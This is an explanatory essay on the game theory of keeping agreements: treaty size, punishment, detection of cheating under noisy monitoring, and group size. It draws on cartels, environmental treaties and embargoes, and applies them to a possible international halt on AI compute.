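Suppose a country loses x by making the cut, and every country, including that one, gains y from it. With x = 4 and y = 3, the largest treaty that can hold has two members. If 150 countries all made the cut, each would have a net gain of 446. But if one then cheated, the other 149 would each have to accept 3 instead of 446 for a period to punish it. They would rather forgive it, and a country considering cheating can work this out. With x = 149 and y = 1, a treaty among all 150 countries can hold, but each loses 149 and gets a benefit of 150, for a net gain of only 1.

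Barrett concludes that a treaty can hold nearly every country to full cooperation only when the total gain is small. He derives this result for discount rates close to zero, so greater patience does not help. He had made a similar argument in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), and Finus, Furini and Rohrer presented a full proof of it thirty years later in *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*.

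A strong habit of keeping treaties does not solve the problem, because countries can refuse to sign. In a second model, Barrett assumes that every country keeps any treaty it joins. With x = 4, y = 3 and five countries, two sign and three stay out. Each signatory gets 2 and each outsider gets 6. A third country would lose 4 and gain 3 by joining, so it stays out. Neither signatory leaves, because the other would then stop cutting too and both would get nothing.

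A treaty might escape the first limit by asking fewer members to punish. Asheim and Holtsmark (2009), in *Renegotiation-Proof Climate Agreements with Full Participation*, limit the number of punishers and find that an efficient agreement among all countries can be weakly renegotiation-proof if the countries are patient enough. In the example with x = 4, y = 3 and 150 countries, a country that cheats for one period saves 4 and loses 3, a net gain of 1. If one other country then stops cutting emissions for a period while the cheat complies, the cheat loses 3, which is enough to deter it if δ is at least one-third. The punisher gains 1 by skipping its own cut, so it has no reason to forgive the cheat.

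The other 148 countries, however, lose 3 each while the punishment lasts, or 444 in total, so they could easily afford to pay the punisher to forgive. The weaker condition leaves out such payments, because it depends only on whether everyone would gain directly from forgiving. A treaty of this kind would be fragile if its members could make side deals.

Karp and Sakamoto (2018), in *Sober optimism and the formation of international environmental agreements*, object to theories in which patient countries stay in a large treaty because they expect that if any country left, only a small treaty would remain. They say the responses supporting such treaties "may be implausible". If one country left a treaty of 150, it is hard to see why most of the others would follow when they could carry on without it.

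Karp and Sakamoto's model needs no deliberate punishment. Any member can reopen negotiations, and nobody knows which agreement will result. Members stay in a successful agreement because new talks might fail repeatedly before producing another. If they were confident of quickly reaching another good agreement, they would leave in the hope of being outsiders next time. But if they had little hope of reaching a good agreement, they would never abandon a mediocre one to try. Karp and Sakamoto call the belief between these extremes "sober optimism". They also show that whether cooperation is weakest where it would be most valuable depends on the assumed costs and benefits.

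Karp and Sakamoto cite a count of 1,270 multilateral environmental agreements since 1800, including amendments and protocols, and note that members usually comply even without explicit sanctions. But countries may mostly sign treaties that require little of them, so this record doesn't settle the argument. Barrett's limit always allows a treaty between two countries, so it is a weaker objection to a halt that needs only the United States and China than to one that needs twenty countries.

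### Why collapse is a poor threat in an embargo

The collapse of an embargo rewards its target and hurts the members that fear the target far more than those that joined reluctantly. A reluctant member loses little from the collapse (a small C − N), and if its companies are eager to sell, it gains a lot by cheating (a large T − C). The threat of collapse is therefore weakest against the member most likely to cheat. The other members are also tempted to forgive that member, because an embargo with one leak may still be better than none.

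A compute halt has the same problem if the loyal states would rather not race, though whether they would resume racing depends on how they see the danger. Members of either kind of agreement might do better to punish only the cheat. The table compares collapse with four alternatives.

| Punishment | Who bears the cost, apart from the cheat | When they might pay it |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse of the agreement | Every loyal member | When the agreement has already lost most of its value |
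| Secondary sanctions | Banks and exporters in the sanctioning state | When their government puts the embargo above their business |
| Loss of supplies or technology | Companies that sell to the cheat | When their government can overrule or compensate them |
| Loss of trade benefits | Exporters and consumers in the loyal states | When the barrier also protects their own producers |
| Loss of reputation | States that turn down later deals with the cheat | When they doubt that the cheat would keep those deals |

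Targeted punishment still requires a member willing to take a loss to carry it out. If B believes that an unpunished breach would end the agreement, it expects to lose C − N = 2 in every later period. At δ = 0.8 that is worth 8 today, so B would accept a loss of up to 8 to punish A. If B thinks the agreement would survive anyway, it has much less reason to accept any loss. And if several members could punish A, each would prefer another to do it. The most likely enforcer is a large state that gets much of the benefit itself, perhaps with an international organisation to hold it to its promise to punish.

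### Punishing only the cheat

Secondary sanctions are penalties that a state imposes on foreign companies or governments for dealing with the target of its embargo. They make a company choose between two markets. Suppose a company earns $10 million a year from the target and $200 million in the sanctioning state. A one-in-ten chance of losing the larger business costs it $20 million on average, so it does better to give up the smaller one. A company with no business in the sanctioning state doesn't face this choice, and may take over the trade others give up. The threat is also less credible against a major bank in an allied country, because excluding the bank would disrupt the sanctioning state's own economy and anger its ally.

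Cutting off supplies does most harm to a cheating state that cannot replace them. A state that depends on imported AI chips would lose future computing power, but it could keep using the chips it already had for the forbidden training. The chip companies would lose a customer and have reason to lobby for an early end to the punishment. If the state learned to make its own chips, the same threat would be weaker the next time. The MIRI draft's rule that only parties may own dangerous AI chips would likewise be weaker against a state with its own chip industry.

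The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is Barrett's main example of trade restrictions that worked. It restricts its parties' trade with non-members. Barrett argues that industrial countries wanted to ban the chemicals even if nobody else did, so the harder tasks were to attract poorer countries and to stop production from moving to non-members. Restricting imports from non-members punished them for staying out and also helped stop production from moving there, so the parties had their own reasons to enforce the restriction. According to Barrett, the Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no comparable way to deter free riders.

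He makes a similar criticism of the later Paris Agreement in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. He suggests that other countries could have paid the extra cost of a cleaner technology to move India away from coal, but they would also have needed a penalty in case India refused. Such payments shift more of the burden of enforcement onto loyal members, who must then fund compliance as well as bear the losses from punishing. They also need a way to stop paying if the recipient cheats.

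The other members lose little at first when a cheat's reputation suffers. The damage becomes a real punishment only when they treat the cheat differently, for instance by refusing to sign another agreement with it, and then they also lose the benefits of that agreement. A state that expects to gain a decisive lead in AI may not care much whether others trust it later.

### Linking one agreement to another

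Members can also make a punishment larger by linking separate agreements, so that a breach of one brings retaliation in both. Bernheim and Whinston (1990), in *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, studied this for firms that compete in several markets and identified the conditions under which such contact makes collusion easier. Thomas (1998), in *Multimarket Contact and Imperfect Information*, explains their result with two markets. In the first, two firms face the familiar threshold of δ ≥ 0.5. In the second, where they might meet half as often, it is δ² ≥ 0.5, or a δ of about 0.71. If cheating in either market brings punishment in both, the conditions combine into

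δ + δ² ≥ 1,

and a δ of 0.62 is enough.

Linkage helps here because the first market has more enforcement power than it needs. At δ = 0.65, δ exceeds the first market's requirement of 0.5 by 0.15, which is enough to cover the second market's shortfall of about 0.08, where δ² is 0.42. At δ = 0.6, the surplus is 0.10 and the shortfall is 0.14, so the linked agreement fails. Linking two identical markets achieves nothing in this model, because a firm that knows it will be punished in both markets will cheat in both at once, which doubles the gain from cheating along with the loss.

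Two governments could support a compute halt by each threatening to end a valuable trade relationship if the other breaks the halt, provided that each gains more from the trade than is needed to keep it going. Governments already close to a tariff war would have little of this surplus. Each would also have to be willing to carry out the threat. If both would rather settle the dispute and go on trading, adding trade to the punishment does not make the threat more credible.

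Linkage can also spread a breakdown from one agreement to another. In an example from Thomas, each of two markets has a 1/4 chance of bad luck that looks like cheating. The chance that cooperation breaks down in both is 1/16 if the firms treat the markets separately, but 7/16 if apparent cheating in either market ends cooperation in both. Thomas acknowledges that these strategies are too simple, but in his fuller model he also finds cases where linking a market in which firms can see everything to one in which they cannot brings no gain. If governments tied a compute halt to their trade relations, a misunderstanding about trade in steel, for example, could end the halt.

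## What if cheating cannot be told apart from bad luck?

The threats examined so far assume that members know when somebody has cheated. Often they see only a noisy signal of one another's conduct, a condition called imperfect monitoring. A seller whose orders fall may have a dishonest rival or may just have had a bad month. The agreement will not last long if the seller retaliates after every bad month, but if it never retaliates, its rivals can cheat freely.

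### Lost customers as evidence

Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, treats the policing of a cartel as a problem of information. Every secret discount may leak. If a rival has a chance p of hearing about any one discount, the chance that it hears about at least one of n is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each secret discount independently has a 1 per cent chance of being detected, a firm that gives 100 discounts has a 63 per cent chance of being caught at least once, and a firm that gives 1,000 has a chance of over 99.99 per cent. A cheat will therefore offer discounts to a few large buyers, and a cartel may hold its price to small shops while losing control of what chain stores pay.

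Rumours of discounts are poor evidence, because an accused firm will deny the discount or blame a disobedient subordinate, and buyers invent low offers to see whether a seller will match them. Stigler concludes that the basic evidence of cheating must be that a firm is getting business it would not otherwise get. A seller therefore has to count the customers it has lost and judge whether chance could explain the number.

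*Introduction to Stiglers Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) describes a seller who expects ten sales a week if everyone is honest. Luck alone leaves this seller with fewer than eight in about a quarter of weeks, which implies a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of about 3. The spread of an average over n weeks is 3/√n, so a longer record is more reliable. If the seller waits until the average shortfall is twice this spread, it needs 4 weeks to notice a rival that takes three sales a week, 9 weeks for two, and 36 weeks for one. The lag condition assumed that L was fixed, but here the cheat partly controls L by choosing how much to steal.

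Stigler calculated how much a cheat could take without arousing suspicion. In one example, ten firms share 100 customers, and 90 per cent of customers normally return to the same seller. A cheat could then take enough customers from any one rival to raise its sales by 5.4 per cent, or enough from all nine to raise them by about 50 per cent. If the nine combined their records, the limit would fall to about 29 per cent. But the combined figures are less reliable, because one of the firms sharing its records might be the cheat.

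Cheating is easier to detect when there are more customers, because random variation in their individual choices averages out, but new customers make it harder to detect because they have no previous supplier who would notice losing them. With ten sellers and 100 existing customers, a cheating seller can increase its sales by 5.9 per cent unnoticed if one new buyer appears per period, and by 17.2 per cent if ten do.

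Some arrangements make cheating much easier to tell from bad luck. Stigler's ideal is a fixed quota for each firm, with inspection of output and compensation for departures from the quota. Governments also help cartels unintentionally when they open sealed bids in public, because every bidder learns what the others bid. A cartel that can detect cheating only slowly has to keep its price close to the competitive one, so that firms gain little by cheating. An arms or compute agreement with weak inspection might similarly last longer if it required less.

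### Price wars that nobody provoked

Stigler's argument was mostly informal. Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) modeled the problem as a repeated game. In it, several firms sell an identical product, and in each period every firm chooses how much to produce without seeing the others' output. The market price depends on their total output and on demand, which fluctuates randomly and which no firm observes directly. A low price could therefore result from a firm producing too much or from customers wanting less.

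The firms agree to restrict output and choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below the trigger, then for K periods they all produce as much as they would without an agreement, before going back to restricting output. Suppose the price averages $100 when everyone complies, the trigger is $80, and a firm that exceeds its quota lowers the average price to $95. The firm sells more today, but a smaller slump can now push the price below $80. The quotas are self-enforcing if the greater risk of triggering those K periods of punishment exactly offsets the extra profit from producing slightly more.

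In this equilibrium no firm cheats, and every firm knows it. When the price falls below the trigger, they know that weak demand is the cause, but they start a price war anyway. If they trusted one another and ignored the low price, each firm would expect the others to ignore the next one too, and would start to overproduce. As with the grim trigger, no firm gains by backing out of the punishment alone.

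Firms in this position restrict output less than a monopolist would. They give up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter.

Before Green and Porter's model, prices that collapsed, stayed low for some weeks and then recovered looked like evidence of failed attempts to collude, and some people argued that governments had no need to intervene in such markets. Green and Porter show that a stable cartel could produce the same pattern. Their model applies only under fairly narrow conditions. The industry must be stable, all firms must see the same imperfect signal of their conduct, and the firms must be unable to punish one of their number without punishing the rest.

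### How much can a noisy alarm deter?

A simpler version replaces the price with an alarm that either sounds or stays silent. Let N = 0, so that C and T measure a member's gain over having no agreement. In each period of cooperation, the alarm sounds with probability f if all members comply and with a higher probability q if one cheats. After an alarm, every member gets 0 for K periods, and then cooperation resumes.

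Let V be the value of the agreement to a member that always complies, counted from the start of a cooperative period. The member gets C now. With probability 1 − f it begins the next period with V again, and with probability f it must wait K periods first. So

V = C + δ(1 − f)V + fδ^(K+1) × V,

which gives

V = C/(1 − δ + fδ(1 − δ^K)).

A member that cheats once gains T − C but raises the chance of an alarm by q − f. An alarm costs it δ(1 − δ^K)V, so compliance pays if

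T − C ≤ δ(q − f)(1 − δ^K)V.

The table uses δ = 0.95 and f = 0.05, so one honest period in twenty sets off a false alarm.

| Length of punishment | Value of the agreement (V) | Largest gain deterred if q = 0.5 | Largest gain deterred if q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 17.6C | 1.07C | 0.12C |
| 10 periods | 14.5C | 2.48C | 0.28C |
| Endless | 10.3C | 4.4C | 0.49C |

If the alarm always caught a cheat and never sounded by mistake, the agreement would be worth 20C, and an endless punishment could deter a gain from cheating of up to 19C. Noise reduces both figures, but it reduces the deterrable gain much more.

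Subtracting 1 from each of the familiar payoffs 5, 3 and 1 gives T = 4, C = 2 and N = 0. The gain from cheating is 2, which equals C. If q = 0.5, three periods of punishment are enough to deter cheating. An endless punishment would also deter it, but the agreement would then collapse after 20 periods on average even if no one cheated. With the three-period punishment, members cooperate in about 20 of every 23 periods, so they should prefer the shortest punishment that works.

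If q = 0.1, no punishment works, however patient the members are. As δ approaches 1, the largest gain that an endless punishment can deter approaches (q/f − 1)C but never reaches it. This limit is 9C for q = 0.5 but only C for q = 0.1. When the evidence is noisy, members need both patience and evidence that is much more likely to appear when someone has cheated than when no one has.

False alarms have a cost even when the threat succeeds. If the punishment is just severe enough to deter cheating, an alarm must cost each member (T − C)/(q − f). Honest members pay that with probability f in each cooperative period, so their average payoff is

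C − (T − C)/(q/f − 1).

For f = 0.05, q = 0.5 and T − C = C, they lose a ninth of C however patient they are.

*Collusion with secret price cuts* (Feinberg and Snyder, 2002) takes a related example from a textbook by the economist Jean Tirole. Two firms share a market that sometimes has no customers. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether its rival undercut it or the market was empty. If the market is empty with probability a, the lowest δ that sustains collusion rises from 0.5 to 1/[2(1 − a)], which is 0.56 for a = 0.1 and 0.67 for a = 0.25. If the market is empty half the time, the firms cannot collude at any δ below 1.

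### Covert sales under an embargo

The members of an embargo face a similar problem when goods reach the target and nobody can prove who sold them.

| Element of the model | In a cartel | In an embargo |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden conduct | A firm exceeds its quota | A member allows covert sales to the target |
| Shared signal | The market price | The price or quantity of banned goods inside the target country |
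| Bad luck | A fall in demand | Smuggling, old stocks or sales by an outside supplier |
| Trigger | The price falls below an agreed level | Banned goods become too cheap or too plentiful there |
| Punishment | All firms produce freely for K periods | All members sell freely for K periods |
| False alarm | A price war after a slump | Members resume sales although none of them cheated |

An outside supplier is a state that has not joined the embargo and can sell what the members withhold. It weakens the embargo by supplying the target and by making a member's covert sales harder to notice. If outsiders sell the target 1,000 machines a year and a member covertly adds 20, the total rises by only 2%, so q is barely larger than f.

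A state under embargo may also try to mislead the members enforcing it. It could plant evidence that one member was selling to it so that the others would start selling too. Buyers in Stigler's account did something similar when they falsely claimed to have been offered discounts in order to get real ones.

Embargo members have an advantage over the firms in Green and Porter's model because some evidence points to a particular culprit. A serial number on a captured machine might identify the state that exported it, and the other members could then punish that state and keep the embargo in place.

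### How much suspicion should members tolerate?

Members can choose how strong the evidence must be before they act. Suppose smugglers bring the target 100 machines per period on average, with a standard deviation of 10, and covert sales by one member would add another 10. The table shows the shortest punishment that deters cheating at each evidence threshold, assuming a bell-shaped distribution, δ = 0.95 and a gain from cheating equal to C.

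| Imports that trigger punishment | False alarm (f) | Alarm if one cheats (q) | Shortest effective punishment | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 15.9% | 50.0% | 7 periods | 0.52C |
| 115 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 7 periods | 0.72C |
| 120 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13 periods | 0.83C |
| 125 | 0.6% | 6.7% | 67 periods | 0.90C |
| 130 | 0.1% | 2.3% | None | – |

A strict threshold catches half of all cheating but wastes almost half the value of the embargo on false alarms. Members do better if they overlook moderately suspicious figures and punish extreme ones heavily. At a threshold of 130 they overlook so much that even an endless punishment does not deter cheating. The threshold of 125 looks best in the table, but members would have to keep up a 67-period punishment that they all knew was probably a mistake. They would be tempted to renegotiate, so 120 may be safer.

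An agreement can also tolerate breaches that everyone knows about. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), lets a country raise trade barriers when an unexpected surge of imports threatens one of its industries. *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation* (Maggi, 1999) points out that other countries may not know whether the emergency is real.

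Lawyers call a breach "efficient" if the party that commits it gains more than everyone else loses. Suppose one country would gain 10 from a temporary tariff and its partners would lose 4. A sanction of 6 would not deter that tariff, but it would deter another country from imposing one that was worth only 3 to it. Park (2009), in *Enforcing International Trade Agreements with Imperfect Private Monitoring*, quotes Schwartz and Sykes, who argue that countries were retaliating too harshly by the end of the GATT period, which discouraged efficient breaches. Schwartz and Sykes regard arbitration over the size of sanctions as the WTO's main innovation.

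This case for leniency holds only if the parties can measure and repair the harm from a breach. That may be possible for covert sales of ordinary goods. Leniency would be much harder to defend for a breach that could give one state a permanent lead in AI.

### When faster reactions fail to help

Noise can also remove the advantage of detecting cheating and responding sooner. In *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce (1991) separate three changes: a lower interest rate, shorter periods during which actions are fixed, and a shorter delay in receiving information. All three have the same effect when monitoring is perfect, but they have to be considered separately when it is imperfect.

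The alarm model shows how a delay in reporting could help. With f = 0.05, q = 0.5, T − C = C and δ = 0.99, three-period punishments deter cheating and give an average payoff of 0.87C if members learn after every period whether the alarm sounded. If they instead learn the results only after every second period, and punish only if the alarm sounded in both periods, the probability that honest members are punished is 0.0025. Cheating in one of the two periods raises this to 0.025, and cheating in both raises it to 0.25. The punishment must now last 66 periods to deter cheating, but honest members suffer it so rarely that their average payoff rises to 0.94C.

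The scheme fails if members see each result immediately. If the first period passed without an alarm, a member would know it could cheat in the second without risking punishment. The scheme also needs patient members. At δ = 0.95, each member would have to lose about 49C after a double alarm, but the whole agreement is worth at most 20C.

*Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) proves a stronger result for two firms that sell identical goods and compete on quantity. If noisy information arrives continuously, without sudden events, and the firms can respond to it quickly, they cannot collude at all. Payments between the firms do not help, because the firms cannot tell from information about their combined conduct which of them should pay.

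A rough calculation suggests why reacting quickly can be so damaging. Suppose cheating shifts the signal by one standard deviation over a month. Over a single day the shift is only about 0.18 of a standard deviation, because the effect of cheating shrinks faster than random movements do as the period gets shorter. If members treat a reading two standard deviations from normal as an alarm, the ratio q/f is about 7 for monthly data and 1.5 for daily data, so members who act on daily data would be reacting mostly to noise.

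The exception for sudden events covers the discovery of a hidden factory, so the theorem does not show that inspectors should wait to report it. The theorem is more relevant to continuous statistics such as prices, trade volumes or electricity use, which members of an embargo or halt could collect daily but judge only every few months.

*Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo, tested how reaction speed affects collusion in a laboratory game with noisy prices by varying how long players had to wait before changing their output. Reacting quickly normally makes collusion easier, but it did not when monitoring was imperfect.

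### Payments between members

A price war meant to punish cheating hurts every cartel member, including the victims of the cheating. In *Collusion under monitoring of sales*, Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) ask whether a cartel can do better if members see how much each firm sold, but not what it charged. They assume that total demand is fixed, so one firm's extra sales come from its rivals.

Punishing everyone does not deter cheating in their model. Suppose two firms agree to start a price war whenever either has more than 70 per cent of the market. A firm that cuts its price slightly raises the chance that its own share will exceed 70 per cent and lowers the chance that its rival's will. These two effects cancel out, so the cut does not make a price war more likely, and the threat of one does not deter the firm however patient it is.

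Collusion becomes possible if firms that sell too much compensate those that sell too little. Suppose each of two firms has a quota of 100 tons a month, and one could offer a secret discount that would take 10 tons of sales from the other and earn it an extra $1,000. If a firm must pay its rival $120 for every ton above its quota, the cheat can expect to pay $1,200, so the discount is not worth offering. An honest firm that sells 115 tons by luck must also pay, but it will receive similar sums in unlucky months. Because the money stays within the cartel, the payments punish cheating without reducing the firms' combined profits.

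Real cartels used this method. Members of the citric acid and sodium gluconate cartels compensated one another through sales between firms. In 1994, an executive of Archer Daniels Midland, which belonged to a cartel in the animal feed additive lysine, told a meeting that if he were sure of selling 67,000 tons by the end of the year, "I frankly don't care what you sell it for." The following January, a colleague reported sales of 68,334 tons.

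Sannikov and Skrzypacz found payments useless because the firms in their model see only a signal of total output. Harrington and Skrzypacz model firms that know how much each of them sold. They assume these figures are accurate and do not address whether firms would report them honestly. The citric acid cartel hired an international accounting firm to audit its members' reports.

An embargo could copy the method if its members kept reliable records of each country's exports, but covert sales are the most likely to go unrecorded. Park also notes that governments rarely compensate one another for breaking trade agreements. They tend to retaliate with tariffs, which harm both sides.

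### Private suspicions and public findings

All the firms in Green and Porter's model see the same price, so they agree on when a punishment has begun. But governments often base their suspicions on secret intelligence or complaints from their own companies. If government A retaliates on evidence that government B has not seen, B may think that A is the one cheating.

Sharing records can prevent this. *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication* (Mouraviev, 2006) models firms that can meet to exchange verified output figures, but risk a fine if the authorities discover the meeting. Very patient firms don't need to meet, because the threat of a price war already deters them from cheating. Very impatient firms would cheat openly, so better evidence would not help. Meetings are worth the risk only for firms in between. Members of a European cartel in choline chloride,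 a feed additive, met every six months to compare their sales, and verified the figures through a trade association.

Verified records may not be essential. *Collusion Enforcement with Private Information and Private Monitoring* (Chan and Zhang, 2012) describes a way for a cartel to enforce an agreement even if it observes none of its members' prices, sales or costs.

Park considers two countries that can each hide trade barriers from the other, such as in how they apply regulations. Each gets a private, noisy signal of what the other is doing. A country that suspects cheating starts a punishment by openly imposing a tariff, so both know it has begun. The arrangement must give countries a reason to act on their real suspicions. A new tariff initially benefits the country that imposes it, so a country might claim to suspect its partner when it does not. But if a tariff war would hurt it too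 much, it might ignore a genuine suspicion. The length of the punishment has to balance these temptations, which limits the threats that countries can use. Under the best such arrangement, countries remove less protection than they could.

A third party can loosen this restriction by announcing its own finding, after which neither country's private suspicions matter. Park models the WTO this way and shows that it can help even if it knows no more than the countries do. The gain is likely to be large when the third party's findings are fairly accurate, because the countries can then use a small punishment aimed at the offender. If findings would trigger punishment too often, the best arrangement in the model threatens a permanent tariff war.

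Maggi studies a different use of public findings. When a strong country breaks its promises to a weak one, the victim may know but be unable to do much about it, while countries that could help may not know. A trade body that verifies and publicises the breach allows those countries to join in the punishment. In Maggi's model, the benefit comes from differences in power and disappears if every pair of countries is evenly matched.

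Maggi also argues that harsher sanctions by third countries add nothing to cooperation beyond a certain point, and that third countries should use the mildest sufficient sanctions if monitoring is slightly imperfect and punishing costs them slightly more than it costs the victim. By 1999, WTO members had never openly imposed collective sanctions. Maggi thinks the possibility may still have deterred strong countries from abusing weak ones, but this is hard to prove because a successful threat leaves little evidence.

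A country under investigation can refuse to cooperate. In Maggi's model, this need not weaken enforcement if the trade body can publicise the refusal, because the other members can treat the refusal itself as a breach. A refusal to admit inspectors is easier to establish than a hidden sale or an undeclared data centre, so a rule against refusing could give members a clear signal in place of a noisy one.

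### A railway cartel and sixteen students

Green and Porter thought American rail freight in the 1880s fitted their model well. The railways had formed a cartel called the Joint Executive Committee, and weekly records of its prices survive. Porter's statistical study of the cartel produced estimates close to the figures in an example from his paper with Green. In that example, the price has a 2.5 per cent chance each week of falling below the trigger and each price war lasts ten weeks, so there is about one price war a year.

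In the alarm model, these figures correspond to f = 0.025 and K = 10. With a weekly δ of 0.998, or about 0.9 a year, the cartel would keep around 80 per cent of the value of uninterrupted cooperation. If a week of cheating earned a railway an extra C, the threat of a price war would deter it as long as cheating raised the weekly chance of a price war to at least 15 per cent. So a cartel could have been very profitable even with a price war every year.

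Green and Porter regard the study as "presumptive evidence" that the railways behaved as their theory describes. They accept that a simplification in the statistical method could have distorted the estimates. It is also hard to tell from the pattern of price wars alone whether each one followed a slump or cheating. That matters because the theory's most surprising claim is that cartels have price wars although nobody cheats.

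Feinberg and Snyder tested the theory in the laboratory with 16 students in anonymous pairs. Each student chose a collusive price, an undercutting price or a punishment price. If both colluded, they earned 75 cents each. If one undercut a colluding partner, the undercutter earned 100 cents and the partner nothing. If both undercut, they earned 25 cents each. If either chose the punishment price, both earned nothing. After each of the later rounds, the game had a two-thirds chance of continuing. The grim trigger needs a δ of only one-third to sustain collusion at these payoffs, so theory allowed it.

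After a practice game with full information, the students saw only their own earnings. They knew that bad luck would sometimes reduce both players' earnings to zero. The researchers told one group of eight whenever this happened, so these students could work out what their partners had done, but did not tell the other eight. The first group chose the collusive price 68 per cent of the time, the same as in the practice game, while the second group did so only 21 per cent of the time. The second group's average earnings fell from 39.5 cents a round in practice to 25.8 cents.

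According to the theory, one round of punishment after each zero would have sustained collusion in the second group. Instead, all four pairs settled into undercutting each other. Most of the collusion had ended before the first piece of bad luck in round 10, so false alarms were not the main cause. The students seem to have undercut each other because they expected cheating to go unnoticed. The second group had also been less cooperative in practice, and eight students are a small sample. Still, the drop is much larger than any in the first group, which suggests real players may find it harder to cooperate under noise than the models imply.

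## Does an agreement get weaker as more members join?

Most of the agreements examined so far have had two members. Adding members can make an agreement harder or easier to keep, depending mainly on who receives the benefit. Firms in a price cartel divide a profit, so each new member leaves less for the others, whereas a country that joins an agreement to cut cross-border pollution increases the benefit to the other members.

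### Dividing a cartel's profit

The two-firm example from Ivaldi and colleagues extends easily to n equal firms that together earn 1 per period at the agreed price. Each gets C = 1/n, a firm that undercuts the rest gets T = 1, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with N = 0. The lag condition δ^L ≥ (T − C)/(T − N) becomes

δ^L ≥ 1 − 1/n.

A member that cheats doubles its profit in a cartel of two and multiplies it by ten in a cartel of ten. At δ = 0.95, the cartel can survive a response lag of at most 13 periods with two members, 4 with five and 2 with ten. With more than twenty members, it fails even if the others respond after one period.

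The formula assumes that all the firms discover the cheating after L periods and then fight a permanent price war. It also assumes that one firm could supply the whole market, which becomes less plausible as the number of firms grows. If a cheating firm could only double its sales, T would be 2/n and the condition would be δ^L ≥ 0.5 for any n, provided a price war still left the firms with no profit. Even in theory, larger numbers do not always weaken a cartel. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) cites standard models of oligopoly (a market with few sellers) in which larger groups need less patience than smaller ones.

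### When restraint benefits every member

Now suppose, as in Barrett's treaty model, that each member that complies bears a cost k and gives every member, itself included, a benefit v. If all comply, each gets C = nv − k. A member that cheats alone avoids the cost but loses the benefit of its own restraint, so T = (n − 1)v. If everyone stops, N = 0. When the others respond after one period, compliance pays if

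δ ≥ (k − v)/((n − 1)v).

With k = 3 and v = 1, the lowest δ that sustains the agreement falls from 0.5 with five members to 0.22 with ten. A member that cheats gains 2 in either case, but once the agreement collapses it loses 2 per period in a group of five and 7 per period in a group of ten.

The result changes if members divide the benefit. Suppose states agree to leave fish in the sea, each state's restraint adds 5 to the total catch, and they share the extra fish equally. Each member then gains v = 5/n from each state's restraint, and the lowest δ that sustains the agreement rises from 0.5 for five members to 0.56 for ten.

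The table gives the longest tolerable lag, in periods, at δ = 0.95. Each column assumes that all members discover a breach at the same time and then abandon the agreement for good.

| Members | Price cartel | Each complier gives 1 to every member | Each complier gives 5 for members to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | None | 31 |
| 3 | 7 | None | 17 |
| 5 | 4 | 13 | 13 |
| 10 | 2 | 29 | 11 |
| 20 | 1 | 43 | 10 |

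Two or three members cannot sustain the agreement in the middle column because their restraint is worth no more to them than it costs.

Norman and Trachtman draw the same distinction in *The Customary International Law Game*, a study of whether unwritten rules between states can affect what states do. They find that more members make a rule harder to sustain when it resembles a cartel or a shared fishery, but can make it easier to sustain when it provides a public good, which everyone can enjoy without using it up. In *The effect of group size on public good provision*, Pecorino (1999) found that when the level of provision is fixed, the lowest δ that sustains cooperation falls towards zero as the group grows.

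These optimistic results need a large response to a single breach. Suppose that only m of the other members stop complying after a breach and the rest carry on. The condition becomes

δ ≥ (k − v)/(mv),

which does not contain n at all. With k = 3 and v = 1, a country that cheats on a treaty of 100 needs a δ of only 0.5 to be deterred if four others respond, exactly as in a treaty of five. If fewer than three respond, no δ below 1 is enough.

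The other members may well prefer to forgive a breach, as Barrett argued. With the same payoffs, his limit for treaties that can survive renegotiation is only four members. Larger groups therefore look stronger in the formula because of a threat to punish that they are less likely to carry out.

Uncertainty about why a member stopped contributing also limits the benefit of adding members. Wang and Zudenkova (2014) model a group whose members are sometimes unable to contribute. In their model, adding members strengthens cooperation while the group is fairly small and weakens it once the group is large.

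A compute halt may not fit any column of the table. The formula for a shared benefit adds up the members' restraint, so nine compliant states out of ten provide nine-tenths of the benefit. If any one developer could cause a catastrophe, restraint by nine of them might provide far less than that. A state that believed this would have little reason to cheat, since cheating would destroy the benefit for itself too. But it would also have little reason to comply if it expected anyone else to cheat.

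### Suspects, leaks and vetoes

The formulas assume that members can see who cheated, or do not need to know. A state that has kept its word knows whom to blame for a breach if the agreement has only one other member, but in an agreement of ten it has nine suspects. Norman and Trachtman give pollution at sea as an example of a violation that states may be unable to trace to the state responsible.

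More members also mean more places where goods can leak. If each member has a 2 per cent chance per year of letting a banned shipment through by accident, the chance of at least one such shipment in a year is 4 per cent with two members and 33 per cent with twenty. If members treat any leak as cheating, false accusations become more common as the group grows.

Bargaining also becomes more complicated. Two states form one pair, ten form 45 and twenty form 190. Under a consensus rule, each newcomer gains a veto. Norman and Trachtman accept the political scientist Kenneth Oye's point that the least patient state limits what a group can sustain, and suggest that patient states may do better to leave impatient ones out. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that larger groups have more trouble monitoring members and organising retaliation. Norman and Trachtman, whose own model assumes perfect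 information, regard this as a conjecture that may not always hold, partly because technology has made both tasks easier in some cases.

The number of members may matter less than the number whose conduct affects the result. Norman and Trachtman quote the lawyer Oscar Schachter's observation that the few states with navies, "perhaps 3 or 4", made most of the law of the sea. Likewise, adding a state to a compute halt strengthens it only if the others benefit from that state's restraint, which depends on whether it could otherwise develop advanced AI or supply the means to do so.

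An embargo has a further problem, because its target will pay more as suppliers withdraw. Suppose ten countries can each make 10 machines for the target, at a cost of 10 per machine. The price per machine is 10 when all ten sell, and rises by 10 for each country that stops. If five countries impose an embargo and one of them cheats, it becomes the sixth seller, gets 50 per machine and makes a profit of 400. If all ten impose the embargo and one cheats, it is the only seller, gets 100 per machine and makes a profit of 900.

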